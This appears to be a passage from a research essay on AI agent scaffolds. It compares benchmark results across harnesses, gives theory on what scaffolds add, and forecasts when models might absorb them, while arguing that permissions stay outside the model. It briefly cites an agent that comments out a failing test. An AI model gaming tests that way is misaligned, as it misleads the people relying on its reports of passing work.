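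The choice of scaffold did matter for some models. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the hard tasks in each of its two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the others, probably because it didn't ask the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit. Otherwise, the scaffolds differed mainly in cost. For one model, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, but Liu and Han found no statistically significant difference in how many tasks the two solved.

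### Scaffolds that reverse the ranking of models

Scaffolds made a much larger difference on difficult command-line tasks. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested 66 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. These are some of their results on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | **57.1%** | 49.2% | 11.1% |
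| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | 17.5% |
| PI | 30.2% | **60.3%** | 11.1% |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | **28.6%** |
| The developer's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 49.2% | 55.6% | – |

*The best score for each model is in bold.*

Claude scores higher than GPT in OpenHands but lower in the other three scaffolds tested with both models. Its five-task lead in OpenHands could be chance, since each score comes from a single run per task. But in PI it is 19 tasks behind, and chance is unlikely to explain a swing that large.

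Li and colleagues traced many differences to how the scaffold reports failures. In 180 of the 192 moments they examined where something had gone wrong, the model itself started the response, which it could do only if it found out about the failure. PI sets no time limit on commands, so 34 runs across two benchmarks waited for a final command that never finished. GPT mostly avoided this by setting its own limits. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action, which ended 48 runs in which Kimi kept sending an edit command with a missing field. openJiuwen prompts the model to continue after a reply is cut short, and 48 of the 100 runs it resumed this way scored above zero.

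These are simple rules rather than knowledge about programming, so the large effects don't necessarily mean that strong models need elaborate workflows. GPT-6 Astra scored highest in PI, a lean scaffold, at $4.66 per task. It scored lower in DeepSeek Harness, at $19.94 per task.

### Whether weaker models depend on scaffolds more

*Harness-Bench* (2026) compares scaffolds across several models on realistic workflows that require an agent to coordinate tools, keep track of its work and recover from errors. According to Li and colleagues' summary, weaker models were more sensitive to the choice of scaffold, and the most common failure was output that didn't meet the task's formal requirements. An agent can fail this way even if it has solved the underlying problem.

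Other studies found conflicting results. Wang and Huang cite an experiment on GAIA, a test for general assistants, in which researchers expected smaller scaffold effects for better models but found the largest gain for the best one. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests long tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 92% of tasks in the Claude Code scaffold and 70% in Codex, while GLM-5.1 passed between 78% and 79% in all four scaffolds. How much a scaffold matters may therefore depend as much on the model's training as on its strength. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), even a scaffold built for accounting significantly improved only one of eight models.

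In November 2026, Wang and Huang ran their own experiment on weak models, testing four with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters in five scaffolds. In 127 of 357 usable runs the agent left none of the required files, and 85 of those runs ended normally, as if the work were done. This happened in 6% of runs with Mingbird, their scaffold, and 69% with mini-SWE-agent, so a minimal loop works well only with a model capable enough to run it. Mingbird's final checks made little difference, but without its rule against repeating the same action, the smallest model's average score fell by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1.

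They also cite both Hu and colleagues and Li and colleagues, but conclude that they can't tell from their own data whether scaffold effects grow or shrink with model size. If a model is too weak to score anything in one scaffold, the gap between scaffolds can only widen as models improve. Once models get full marks in both scaffolds, the gap can only have closed. A study that covers only part of the range of model ability can therefore find either trend.

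### When a model can learn its scaffold's job

A model could make a scaffold unnecessary by learning to do what the scaffold does. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) tested this by recording a model working inside a scaffold and training a "student" model on the records. The student then had to solve the same kind of problem without the scaffold, in one continuous output.

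In one task, a small network wrote sequences of nested brackets while the scaffold undid steps that looked unpromising. In another, it solved box-pushing puzzles with the help of a search algorithm. Students of the same size never matched the network and scaffold together. More records, longer training and other record formats didn't close the gap. Three other changes did:

- *A larger student.* Large enough students matched the combined system and then overtook it.
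- *A simpler scaffold.* When the scaffold only deleted a fixed number of symbols after an error, a student of the same size matched it on familiar problems, though not completely on unfamiliar ones.
- *More written reasoning.* On arithmetic problems with 20 operations, a network that had learned to write out 19 or 20 steps did as well alone as with the scaffold. With only a few steps, it did much worse alone.

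Gai and colleagues also prove that such a gap must exist in some cases. In their example, the task is to determine whether any route leads from place $s$ to place $t$ on a map of $N$ places connected by one-way roads. The model only has to determine whether a road leads directly from one place to another, which it can look up in a table. The scaffold keeps a list of the places it has reached, queries the model about the roads out of each, and finds the answer after at most $N^2$ queries.

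A student without the scaffold has to answer from the whole map. Under standard assumptions, a transformer whose number of layers stays fixed as the map grows can solve only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, the class that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. Route-finding is one of the hardest problems in another class, $\mathsf{NL}$, so if a student could always solve it, all of $\mathsf{NL}$ would be inside $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Most theorists believe that this is false, though nobody has proved it.

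A short chain of written reasoning doesn't help. With $k$ possible symbols and about $c \log_2 n$ steps for an input of length $n$, the number of possible chains is roughly

$$k^{c \log_2 n} = n^{c \log_2 k}$$

This number grows only polynomially, so a circuit can check every chain at once with just two more layers. The argument doesn't apply to much longer chains, because the student can write out the search in them. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that today's models, which can reason for thousands of tokens, will learn to do such a scaffold's job. It also applies only to getting every possible map right, rather than just typical ones.

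The last experiment used a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on competition mathematics. The scaffold collected several solutions and had the model combine them in stages. It reached 43.6% with 85 calls to the model, compared with about 31% for a single attempt. A student of the same size levelled off near 36%, below the scaffold, just as the chess network that learned from Stockfish's searches played worse than Stockfish. A student with 4 billion parameters beat the scaffold, but it probably knew more mathematics to begin with, so its score doesn't prove that it learned the scaffold's method.

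All these scaffolds reorganise the model's own reasoning. Many scaffolds used in practice also run programs and give the model the results, which it can't always work out for itself.

### Training inside a scaffold

Developers can also train a model while it works inside a scaffold. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses a simplified version of Agentless, in which the code still controls the workflow, and applies reinforcement learning only to the repair step. The model therefore gets better at writing patches but doesn't learn to plan the work.

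Training in a full loop can also teach planning and tool use. Li and colleagues describe Polar, a method that intercepts the calls between an unmodified scaffold and its model and turns them into training data. For one model, training improved the score by 0.6 points in Qwen Code, the scaffold from the model's own developer, and by 22.6 points in Codex. This is probably because the model could already use Qwen Code well, and much of what it learned in Codex was how to use Codex.

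Such training can make a model dependent on one scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another, while models without that training varied far less. Training in several scaffolds at once may help, but some models fail too consistently in a scaffold to start learning there. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026), all 1,000 attempts by the model Seed-Coder-8B in OpenHands ended in a scaffold error, as did all 1,000 in Qwen Code.

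In the earlier fields, joint training was a way to remove hand-built parts. With agents, it changes only the model and leaves the scaffold's code as it is, which may make the model and scaffold harder to separate.

### Scaffolds that models write

Models can also take over designing the scaffold, while the scaffold itself remains in code. Designing one by hand takes a lot of work. For example, *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) notes that two bug-fixing benchmarks come with a different version of the agent for each programming language.

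Early methods for designing scaffolds automatically tried many designs and kept those that scored well, which was expensive. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one such search, ADAS, at about $500 for a single agent, using only 20 sample tasks. In ReCreate's own method, a second agent reads the records of successful and failed runs, finds out what went wrong and edit the scaffold's prompts, tools or workflow. The method then combines the edits from several tasks and keeps what seems useful in general. In one case, agents often submitted an empty patch because they had saved their changes too early, and adding one check before submission raised the success rate by over 2%. Starting from a minimal scaffold, ReCreate did better than human-designed agents across 13 test settings.

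Seong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build*, propose adding another level, at which an agent also improves the procedure that improves the scaffold. They haven't reported any results yet.

*Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (Li, Li et al., 2026) goes furthest in moving work out of the model. Its system, Growing Harness, starts with a model and tools but no strategy. After a group of failures, an optimising model rewrites only the functions involved, and the system undoes the changes if the success rate on a separate set of tasks falls. Routine decisions, such as when to refine a search or stop, gradually become ordinary code, and the agent calls its model only for questions of meaning.

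On two benchmarks of web research and website tasks, this approach used 76% to 92% fewer model calls than a standard tool-using loop. On the website tasks, its success rate stayed at about 45% with models from 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, while the standard loop's rate fell to 6.7% with the smallest model. Moving decisions from the model back into code can therefore help an agent that repeats similar tasks, even when nobody writes that code by hand.

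## Forecasting the end of agent scaffolding from earlier lags

The lags in earlier fields can't give a useful date for the end of agent scaffolding. Based on those lags, the parts that plan and organise an agent's work could be replaced anytime from early 2027 to the mid-2030s, or never. Choosing a different start date or measure of progress moves the forecast by years. For the parts that restrict what an agent may do, there is no usable lag from any earlier field.

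The forecasting argument has four premises:

1. Scaffolds correspond to the hand-built parts of earlier hybrids.
2. Agents are at an identifiable point in the sequence that earlier hybrids went through.
3. The earlier lags are a fair sample of how long hybrids last.
4. Calendar time is the right clock.

If all four are true, we can add the earlier lags to the date when agents first worked well, which gives a range of dates for end-to-end learning to replace agent scaffolding.

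### Decisions, access and limits

Some parts of a scaffold make decisions, such as how to split up a task or what the model should remember. Others give the model access to something, such as a shell or a database, or limit what it can do. The closest earlier parts had very different fates:

| Scaffold part | Closest earlier part | What happened to the earlier part |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow or separate planner | R-CNN's separately trained stages | One network took over within two years |
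| Rules for what enters the prompt or memory | The 11-word window in Devlin and colleagues' translation feature | Attention let the network choose which words to use |
| Specialised tools that prepare information | AlphaGo's hand-made inputs | AlphaGo Zero learned from much simpler ones |
| Trying several solutions and testing them | Tree search in Go and chess | Still in use, and still adds a lot of strength |
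| Shell, files and web access | The rules of Go, which DeepMind gave to AlphaGo Zero | Still supplied |
| Permissions and spending limits | No close match | – |

Only the first three rows support a forecast for the parts that make decisions. A model can learn to write better database queries, but training can't teach it what a customer ordered this morning. Running a test also gives the model new information, much as search does for a chess program.

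Gu (2026), in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling*, gives another reason to keep permissions outside the model. Agents work with private files and credentials, so developers need to control permissions, undo changes and trace mistakes, however good the model is. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* ("harness" is another word for scaffold), writes that "A model that absorbs permissions into itself has dissolved permissions." *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues similarly that an agent's work should be checked by comparing the real state of the environment with the goal and its limits, instead of asking the same model whether it succeeded.

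Machine translation gives some reason to doubt that people will insist on such control. Companies gave up phrase tables, which were easy to correct, when neural systems translated better. But a bad translation usually does less damage than an agent that deletes a database. Translation companies also had to choose between the phrase table and the better system, whereas agent developers can let a model do all the planning and still keep a permission check. The forecast below therefore covers only the parts of the scaffolding that make decisions.

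Agents also developed in a different order. In speech recognition and translation, researchers added neural networks to existing systems, whereas with agents the language model came first and developers wrote scaffolds to make up for its weaknesses. End-to-end learning could still take over quickly, as it did after R-CNN, which was also built around an existing network. But the start date is harder to choose for agents, because the first hybrids had no established non-neural agent to beat.

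### Where agents are in the sequence

McAteer's history includes two possible start dates. ReAct, published in October 2022, prompted a model to alternate between reasoning and actions. In spring 2023, AutoGPT and BabyAGI gave models far more independence than they could handle. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task only about 36% of the time. Developers of coding assistants then put people back in charge of each step. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and in McAteer's account it succeeded because models had become reliable enough to run the loop themselves.

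ReAct resembles the first hybrid speech recognisers of 1990, and Claude Code resembles the successful ones of 2011. By the rule used for the other fields, Claude Code's release in February 2025 is the better start date. But one could also argue for several dates between the two releases, such as 2024, when scaffolds first fixed a substantial share of real software bugs.

The current stage of agents is also unclear because it depends on the task. Elaborate scaffolds add little when a strong model fixes a well-described bug, but they still help it write a complete program. The earlier fields also didn't share a common sequence of stages in which to place agents. The forecast can do without stages, since it needs only a start date and a clearly defined end, but it then depends heavily on which start date is chosen.

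### Why agents may not behave like the six cases

The six cases are a weak sample, and agents differ from most of them in two ways, one of which makes the forecast earlier and the other later.

A developer can easily remove a planning step from an agent by deleting some code and editing a prompt, then test the result. Speech researchers had to wait four years after the hybrids' win for an end-to-end recogniser that worked at all. This suggests that the lag should be shorter for agents.

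However, simple and elaborate agents can use the same model, so a better model helps both immediately. The closest earlier case is speech translation, where cascades have stayed competitive by adopting new language models. This suggests a longer lag for agents, because better models favour the simpler design only if they improve at the scaffold's work faster than developers find new work for the scaffold.

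### A forecast in calendar years

The forecast needs an event that somebody could check:

*With the same model and budget, an agent that has only a loop, a shell and access limits does at least as well as the best elaborate scaffold on a broad set of long, open-ended tasks, and this is true of most leading models.*

This standard is easier to meet than the one for the earlier crossovers because it requires only a tie, not a win. A tie is enough because developers can remove a part that adds nothing. The results on writing complete programs suggest that the event hasn't happened yet.

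This forecast starts from Claude Code in February 2025 and uses the lenient rule, which, unlike the strict one, doesn't count tree search or non-maximum suppression as hand-built parts. In the survival estimate, half of the takeovers come at two years, a quarter at eight, and the last quarter after more than ten years or never. Adding these lags to the start date gives February 2027, February 2033, and some time after February 2035, if ever. The middle half of the estimate runs from February 2027 to February 2033.

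The first date is less exact than it looks because the lags are differences between calendar years, so "two years" can mean anything from just over one year to just under three. The estimate therefore doesn't imply even odds that end-to-end learning will take over in the next two months.

Now start with ReAct in October 2022. The two-year lags would have ended in October 2024 without a takeover, so the three quick cases no longer apply. Agents have already lasted four years on this count, and the chance that they also last beyond the eighth is

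$$\frac{S(8)}{S(4)} = \frac{0.25}{0.50} = 50\%$$

where $S$ is the same survival estimate. The other half of the estimate falls in October 2030.

| Start date | Rule | Estimated chance that the event has happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Lenient | 50% by February 2027, 75% by February 2033 |
| February 2025 | Strict | 17% by February 2027, 33% by February 2033, 67% by February 2036 |
| October 2022 | Lenient | 50% by October 2030 |
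| October 2022 | Strict | 20% by October 2030, 60% by October 2033 |

*The October 2022 rows assume no takeover in the first four years.*

Moving the start date 28 months earlier makes the first likely date almost four years later. With the earlier start, agent scaffolding has already lasted longer than the short lags, so the forecast rests only on the longer ones.

### Years or doublings

Adding lags in years assumes that AI improves about as fast now as it did when end-to-end learning replaced the earlier hybrids. A forecaster could instead assume that replacement requires a certain amount of progress, however long that takes.

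METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of such progress. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of the tasks it is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. METR's older estimate was that this horizon doubled every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Over two years, the horizon grows about 11-fold at the old rate and about 100-fold at the new one.

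If a takeover needs a fixed number of doublings, the lag shrinks in proportion to the doubling time $D$:

$$L_{\text{now}} = L_{\text{then}} \times \frac{D_{\text{now}}}{D_{\text{then}}} = 8 \text{ years} \times \frac{3.6}{7} \approx 4.1 \text{ years}$$

| Clock, starting in February 2025 | Two-year lag ends | Eight-year lag ends | Ten-year lag ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | February 2027 | February 2033 | February 2035 |
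| Doubling every 3.6 months instead of 7 | February 2026 | March 2029 | April 2030 |
| Doubling every 89 days instead of 7 months | December 2025 | June 2028 | April 2029 |

The last row uses an estimate from METR (2026) of the doubling time since 2024. METR estimated 109 days, or about 3.6 months, until it changed its set of tasks in January and got 89 days. The choice of tasks alone moves the end of the eight-year lag by nine months.

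With the faster clock, the dates forecast from the long lags come years earlier, but the two-year lags are ruled out. On either version, those lags ended by February 2026, and end-to-end learning had not replaced agent scaffolding by then. The earliest remaining date is therefore in 2028 or 2029, later than the February 2027 date in the calendar forecast.

Converting the lags this way has several problems. The seven-month figure comes from models released since 2019, but most of the completed lags ended before then. Doublings may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR also has to run each model in a scaffold, and it chooses one that suits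 the model. A better scaffold can therefore lengthen the horizon, which makes the horizon an awkward measure for forecasting the end of scaffolds.

Benchmarks may exaggerate progress on ordinary work, too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's real-work horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

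The doubling time is more robust than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend to allow for uncertainty in the human task times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change would move the end of the eight-year lag by about five months.

Nobody knows whether the current pace will last. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which summarizes METR's assessment of Anthropic, reports that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. *METR Time Horizons*, an earlier commentary, instead predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending.

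Even short-range forecasts have been difficult. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. Less than two months later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called such forecasts much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, close to the original prediction.

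Computing power is another possible clock, and it fits Sutton's argument best. The same formula applies, with $D$ as the doubling time of compute. If compute grew equally fast in both periods, this clock would give the same dates as calendar years. The end date of an eight-year lag could then differ by almost four years between the compute and capability clocks.

Progress in model capability is probably a better guide than calendar time for estimating when models can do a scaffold's planning. Calendar time suits the later stage, when companies have to test and replace working products, as the slow replacement of hybrid speech recognisers showed.

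### What people expect to happen to scaffolds

In *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, Hanchung Lee (2026) expects the next generation of models to absorb almost all of today's scaffolds. Lee says separate planners, memory layers, tool wrappers and elaborate teams of agents are already disappearing, and that developers will soon train multi-agent workflows into models. Lee advises treating the scaffold around an application as a "90-day artifact", but makes an exception for production limits, such as lists of permitted tools, restricted credentials and a kill switch.

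One of Lee's own examples weakens the prediction about memory. Letta Code, a scaffold built around memory, scored 59.1% with Claude Opus 4.5 on a benchmark reported by Letta Code's developers, compared with 41.6% for Claude Code with the same model. Memory design therefore still mattered for that model.

McAteer also expects models to absorb scaffolding, through a repeating cycle in which developers train a model inside a scaffold, the model learns part of the scaffold's job, and engineers delete that part. The best example is context compression, or compaction. OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as its first model trained to use compaction to work across several context windows. But a scaffold can still add a lot. McAteer reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI added compaction and let the model keep its earlier reasoning.

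Gu, at Berkeley, expects progress to depend as much on the system around the model as on the model itself. Gu divides an agent into the model and five other components: memory, context construction, routing to tools and sub-agents, the control loop, and verification and governance. Gu accepts that stronger models will make fewer mistakes, but argues that they won't remove problems such as outdated memories or overly broad permissions. For example, a note about where a function is defined can become wrong when somebody reorganises the code, and the agent may still act on it confidently.

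Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaClaw*, go further and expect scaffolds to become the main difference between products as models converge. They cite an experiment by the software company LangChain, in which changing only the scaffold raised a model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5%. The experiment shows that scaffold design mattered for one model at one time, but it can't show that it will matter more with later models. Both papers also present their authors' own scaffolds, so the authors have a stake in the answer.

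Scaffolds can also grow through use. Addy Osmani's *Agent Harness Engineering* recommends turning every mistake an agent makes into a permanent rule or automatic check. If an agent comments out a failing test, for instance, the team adds an instruction never to do that. Some of these rules record a particular team's preferences, which even a better model would need to be given.

Philipp Schmid's *The importance of Agent Harness in 2026* is closer to Lee's position and advises developers to "Build to Delete". It recommends providing reliable basic tools and letting the model plan, while keeping safeguards, retries and checks in code that is easy to change. In *Artisanal shims for the bitter lesson age*, Raykar similarly expects prescriptive workflows to disappear but retries and reliable execution to stay. Raykar would also keep sub-agents and context compression, because training hasn't extended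 models' context windows as reliably as it has improved their other abilities.

Lee and Gu agree more than their headlines suggest, since both keep permissions outside the model. They disagree about memory, context and routing, so those are the parts to test.

### What companies have removed

Some companies' accounts of simplifying their agents don't show that a model took over the scaffold's work, though such accounts are often cited as evidence of absorption. Schmid says that Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent, rebuilt its scaffold five times in six months to remove rigid assumptions. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025), the company's own account from July 2025, reports four rebuilds, each made after the company found a better way to shape the model's context. A fifth may have come later. These rebuilds show only that scaffolds can be short-lived.

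Manus also kept a lot of hand design. Its code controls which tools the model can choose at each point. Its agent stores information in files and keeps rewriting a to-do list so that the goal stays near the end of a long prompt. Ji chose to work on context instead of training a model so that the company could ship improvements in hours rather than weeks and benefit from other companies' new models.

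Vercel, a web-hosting company, offers a better example. Its agent d0 answers employees' questions by writing database queries. Qu's *We Removed 80% of Our Agent's Tools* describes how the team spent months on specialised tools and prompts, then replaced most of them with a single tool for running shell commands. ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025) reports that, with Claude Opus 4.5, the success rate rose from 80% to 100% and the agent ran 3.5 times faster with 37% fewer tokens. The test was probably small, since both success rates are round numbers.

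The new d0 still relied on files that define the company's data, and Vercel's page on the project mentions a read-only schema. The developers removed hand-made ways of reaching this information but kept the information itself and a limit on access. Vercel made a similar change to an agent that summarises sales calls. According to Vercel's *How to build agents with filesystems and bash*, the cost fell from about $1.00 to $0.25 per call and the summaries improved.

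GitHub cut the default tools in its Copilot coding assistant from 40 to 13, but added scaffolding in the form of two systems that group tools and select which ones to offer the model. Together the changes raised success rates by two to five percentage points on benchmarks including SWE-bench Verified.

Anthropic comes closest to showing absorption directly, because it tried the same scaffold with two models. *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early when its prompt was nearly full, so Anthropic's engineers made the scaffold reset the context. They then used that scaffold with Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic cites the result as an example of how workarounds can become outdated when models improve.

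Prompts have also become shorter. Raykar reports that OpenAI's Codex prompt went from about 300 lines to 100 with a new model, and McAteer quotes an Anthropic employee who said the team had deleted 80% of Claude Code's system prompt. A shorter prompt alone is weak evidence that scaffolding is shrinking, since the code around it can grow.

Scaffolds can also seem to disappear when teams are still using them. *Harness engineering when reasoning is exponential* (2026) reports that teams no longer build scaffolds from scratch, because Anthropic and OpenAI sell ready-made ones. A customer who deletes thousands of lines of code may be using the vendor's code instead.

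### Observations that would settle it

The most direct test of whether models learn to do what scaffolding does for them would compare an older and a newer model from the same family. Researchers would run both in the same scaffold, remove its planning, memory rules and sub-agents one at a time, and repeat each run often enough to rule out chance. If models do learn these functions, the removals should hurt the older model and make little difference to the newer one. The tasks have to be hard enough that neither model comes close to a perfect score.

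Other signs of absorption would be:

- the share of failures that the best elaborate scaffold prevents falls towards zero over several model releases, including in scaffolds that the developer didn't use for training;
- the total amount of decision-making code shrinks, counting vendors' code as well as customers';
- new models keep their performance when engineers replace a specialised scaffold with a plain loop.

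The case for absorption would weaken if each new model gained as much from planning and memory code as the previous one, or if developers kept replacing deleted parts with new ones that helped just as much. McAteer predicts that by August 2027 every company building agents will offer settings for when an agent may interrupt its user. If that happens, scaffolds will have gained a new part, but we will learn little from it about whether models can plan without a scaffold.

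The researchers would also need to fix the set of tasks in advance, because people give models longer jobs as the models improve, and a scaffold may help most on jobs that a model can barely do. Models could then stop needing every planning rule written in 2026 while the best agents of 2030 still depended on new ones.
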